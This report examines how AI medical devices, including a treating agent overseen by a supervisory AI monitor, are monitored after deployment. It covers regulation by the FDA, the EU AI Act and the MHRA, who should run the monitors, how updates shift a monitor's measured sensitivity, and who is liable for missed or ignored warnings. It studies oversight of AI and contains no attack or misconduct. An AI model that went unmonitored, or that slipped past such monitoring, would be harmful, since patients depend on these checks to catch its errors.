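In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists monitoring tools, data sources and triggers for reassessment among the topics. Medical Device Network reports that the agency asked because companies test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions.

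In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises its ideas for monitoring these devices in use, including repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it in practice. If it did, the tests described above would matter more, because a weak monitor would then help justify selling a product that had been tested less.

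The paper proposes rating risk partly by how independently the software acts. One category is software that acts under a health professional's supervision, and the next is fully autonomous software. A treating agent supervised only by another agent would seem to count as fully autonomous, however good the supervisor is.

None of this is binding. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Comments were due by 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 arrived. The agency official in charge of digital health has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative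 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that this guidance could take months or years.

The European Union's AI Act is already law, though its main duties don't yet apply. It classes many medical devices that contain AI as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. Article 26 requires hospitals that use the system to monitor it too, and to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the revised dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, with the later date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Because Article 14 refers to oversight by people, a supervisory agent could help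 a hospital to comply but couldn't replace the person.

Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to meet stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale, but these rules apply to medical devices in general. The MHRA's AI Airlock has tested a monitoring dashboard but has not made one compulsory. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in October 2026.

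### Who should run the monitor?

The three main candidates differ in what they know and in what they stand to lose from a warning:

| Who runs it | Access to data | Conflict of interest | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Knows the model and its training data, but often not what happened to the patients | A warning may cost sales | Spread across all customers |
| Hospital | Has patients' records and knows about local changes, but usually can't see inside the model | A warning creates work and may mean giving up a product it has paid for | Each hospital pays for its own monitor |
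| Accrediting body | Sees what vendors and hospitals submit | May depend on fees from the organisations it judges | Shared through fees |

Fang and colleagues, who developed Stanford's bleed monitor, argue that hospitals can't do this alone because they differ so much in their experience with AI and in the obstacles they face. They suggest that policymakers require vendors to make monitoring possible as a condition of deployment. Because vendors are often unwilling to reveal how their models work, an independent body may also need to oversee the monitoring. For radiology, they propose the American College of Radiology, which already accredits imaging facilities and has begun to develop an accreditation process for AI. They want that process to include real-time monitoring.

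The College would bring expertise and could compare many hospitals. It is also the professional body of radiologists, whose work these products may change or replace, so it isn't entirely neutral. Fang and colleagues also have an interest, since a monitoring requirement would create demand for monitors like theirs. These interests are reasons to publish the test results, though they don't refute the proposal.

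Paragon Health Institute prefers a voluntary arrangement with two parts. For some products, hospitals would periodically rerun the manufacturer's original test data and check that the results were still acceptable, testing less often if the product proved stable. For products whose outputs vary by design, such as those based on language models, hospitals would pool summaries of errors and safety problems in a shared registry, which a health records company or another data specialist could run. Manufacturers would not see patients' data, and hospitals would not see the manufacturers' code.

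Rerunning the original tests takes little work and would reveal a change in the product but not in the hospital, because the old test data contain no images from a new scanner, for example. The data also preserve the manufacturer's mistakes, so the original Epic sepsis model could have passed every year if it was tested against Epic's own definition of sepsis. Letting a health records company run the registry could also create a conflict of interest, because the company may sell clinical AI of its own, as Epic did.

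The registry itself is a better idea, because pooling data across hospitals solves much of the problem of failures being rare. A hospital whose AI fails 100 times a year needs three years to collect 300 failures, while 30 such hospitals need about five weeks. The pooled result would still be an average, so it might hide a hospital where the monitor worked badly. Pooling would also help small hospitals, which Paragon Health Institute worries will fall further behind if every buyer has to pay for its own surveillance.

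Dividing the work seems better than giving it all to one party. The hospital has to run the monitor day to day, since only its staff can call a patient or stop an agent at night. The vendor should provide technical access and announce its updates. An outside body should test the monitor on failures that neither the hospital nor the vendor has seen, because their interests are most likely to influence the result of this testing.

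### Updates to either system

A test result applies only to the versions of the primary system and the monitor that were tested together. Suppose an agent makes 200 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and the monitor catches all the obvious errors and half the subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 250 out of 300, or 83%. The vendor then fixes 150 of the obvious errors. The monitor now catches 100 of the remaining 150 errors, so its sensitivity falls to 67% even though the monitor itself hasn't changed. Patients are no worse off, because the monitor still misses 50 errors, but the hospital's 83% figure is no longer correct.

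Many medical products that use language models will run on another company's foundation model, so the company that sells the product may not control updates to the model. According to Covington, the FDA holds the product's manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device. The FDA has also asked how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect changes to the foundation model. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* adds that monitoring may need to cover the foundation model as well as the product. If the agent and its monitor use the same foundation model, a single update could introduce the same mistake into both.

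When a manufacturer first applies to the FDA, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how it will test them. Lenz thinks such plans could help, but points out that a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct change to trigger a new test. Congress may also loosen the process. A Senate discussion draft, open for comment until 1 December 2026, would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

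A hospital can't adjudicate 30,000 cases after every update, but it could keep a library of a few hundred past failures and run every new version of the monitor on them, which takes minutes. The library is less useful when the primary system changes, because the new version will make different errors. The hospital should then run both systems in shadow mode or return to clinician sign-off until it has collected examples of the new errors. On Kadoury and colleagues' platform, a model returns to silent testing if its performance gap between patient groups widens. If the problem persists, the hospital goes back to the previous version, which works only if the vendor still supports it.

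### Liability for silence and for ignored warnings

Frameworks for clinical AI liability were still under debate in November 2026, according to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz.

If the supervisory agent approves the doubled dose of spironolactone and the patient's potassium rises to a dangerous level, she might have a claim against the maker of the treating agent, the maker of the supervisory agent, or the clinic that relied on them. Each could blame the others. The treating agent's maker could argue that the supervisory agent was there to catch such errors, and the supervisory agent's maker could argue that no monitor catches everything.

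In the United States, the learned intermediary rule may shield manufacturers from some claims by a patient if they told the doctor about a product's risks and the doctor decided that it suited the patient. Paragon Health Institute argues that this protection would not apply to complex AI that is hard to explain, because the doctor can't assess all of its risks. This prediction about how courts will reason is more convincing for ADVOCATE's agents than for a bleed detector, because a cardiologist may prescribe the treating agent, but nobody reviews most of its later dose changes.

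When a monitor gives no warning, it may have checked the case and found no problem, it may never have run, or its warning may have been lost. If the case needed a warning, the first cause points to the monitor's maker, and the other two may point to whoever maintains the connections. The clinician can't tell these causes apart unless the system displays the difference. A monitor needs at least the features of Kadoury and colleagues' platform, which gives a reason whenever a model hasn't run and logs the time, the software version, the inputs and outputs, and what the clinician did.

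If a clinician dismisses a correct warning, the same log will be evidence against them. Whether they were careless should depend partly on how often the warnings are correct. In the earlier example of a very accurate treating agent, 13 out of 14 warnings were false, and a clinician might have had hundreds to read. In that case, the hospital would deserve much of the blame because it chose the threshold and the staffing.

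Logging can also discourage hospitals from monitoring, because a hospital that records a decline in accuracy and does nothing for two months may be easier to sue than one that never checked. A legal duty to monitor would remove this advantage of not monitoring, as would a rule that treats failure to monitor as negligence in itself.

Until the law is clearer, hospitals can settle some of these questions in their contracts with the makers of the AI and the monitor. The contracts should say who receives warnings and how quickly they must respond, who keeps the logs, how much notice each maker gives of an update, and who pays if the monitor misses a type of error it had passed a test for detecting. These terms determine how the three parties share the cost of a claim, but they don't bind the patient.
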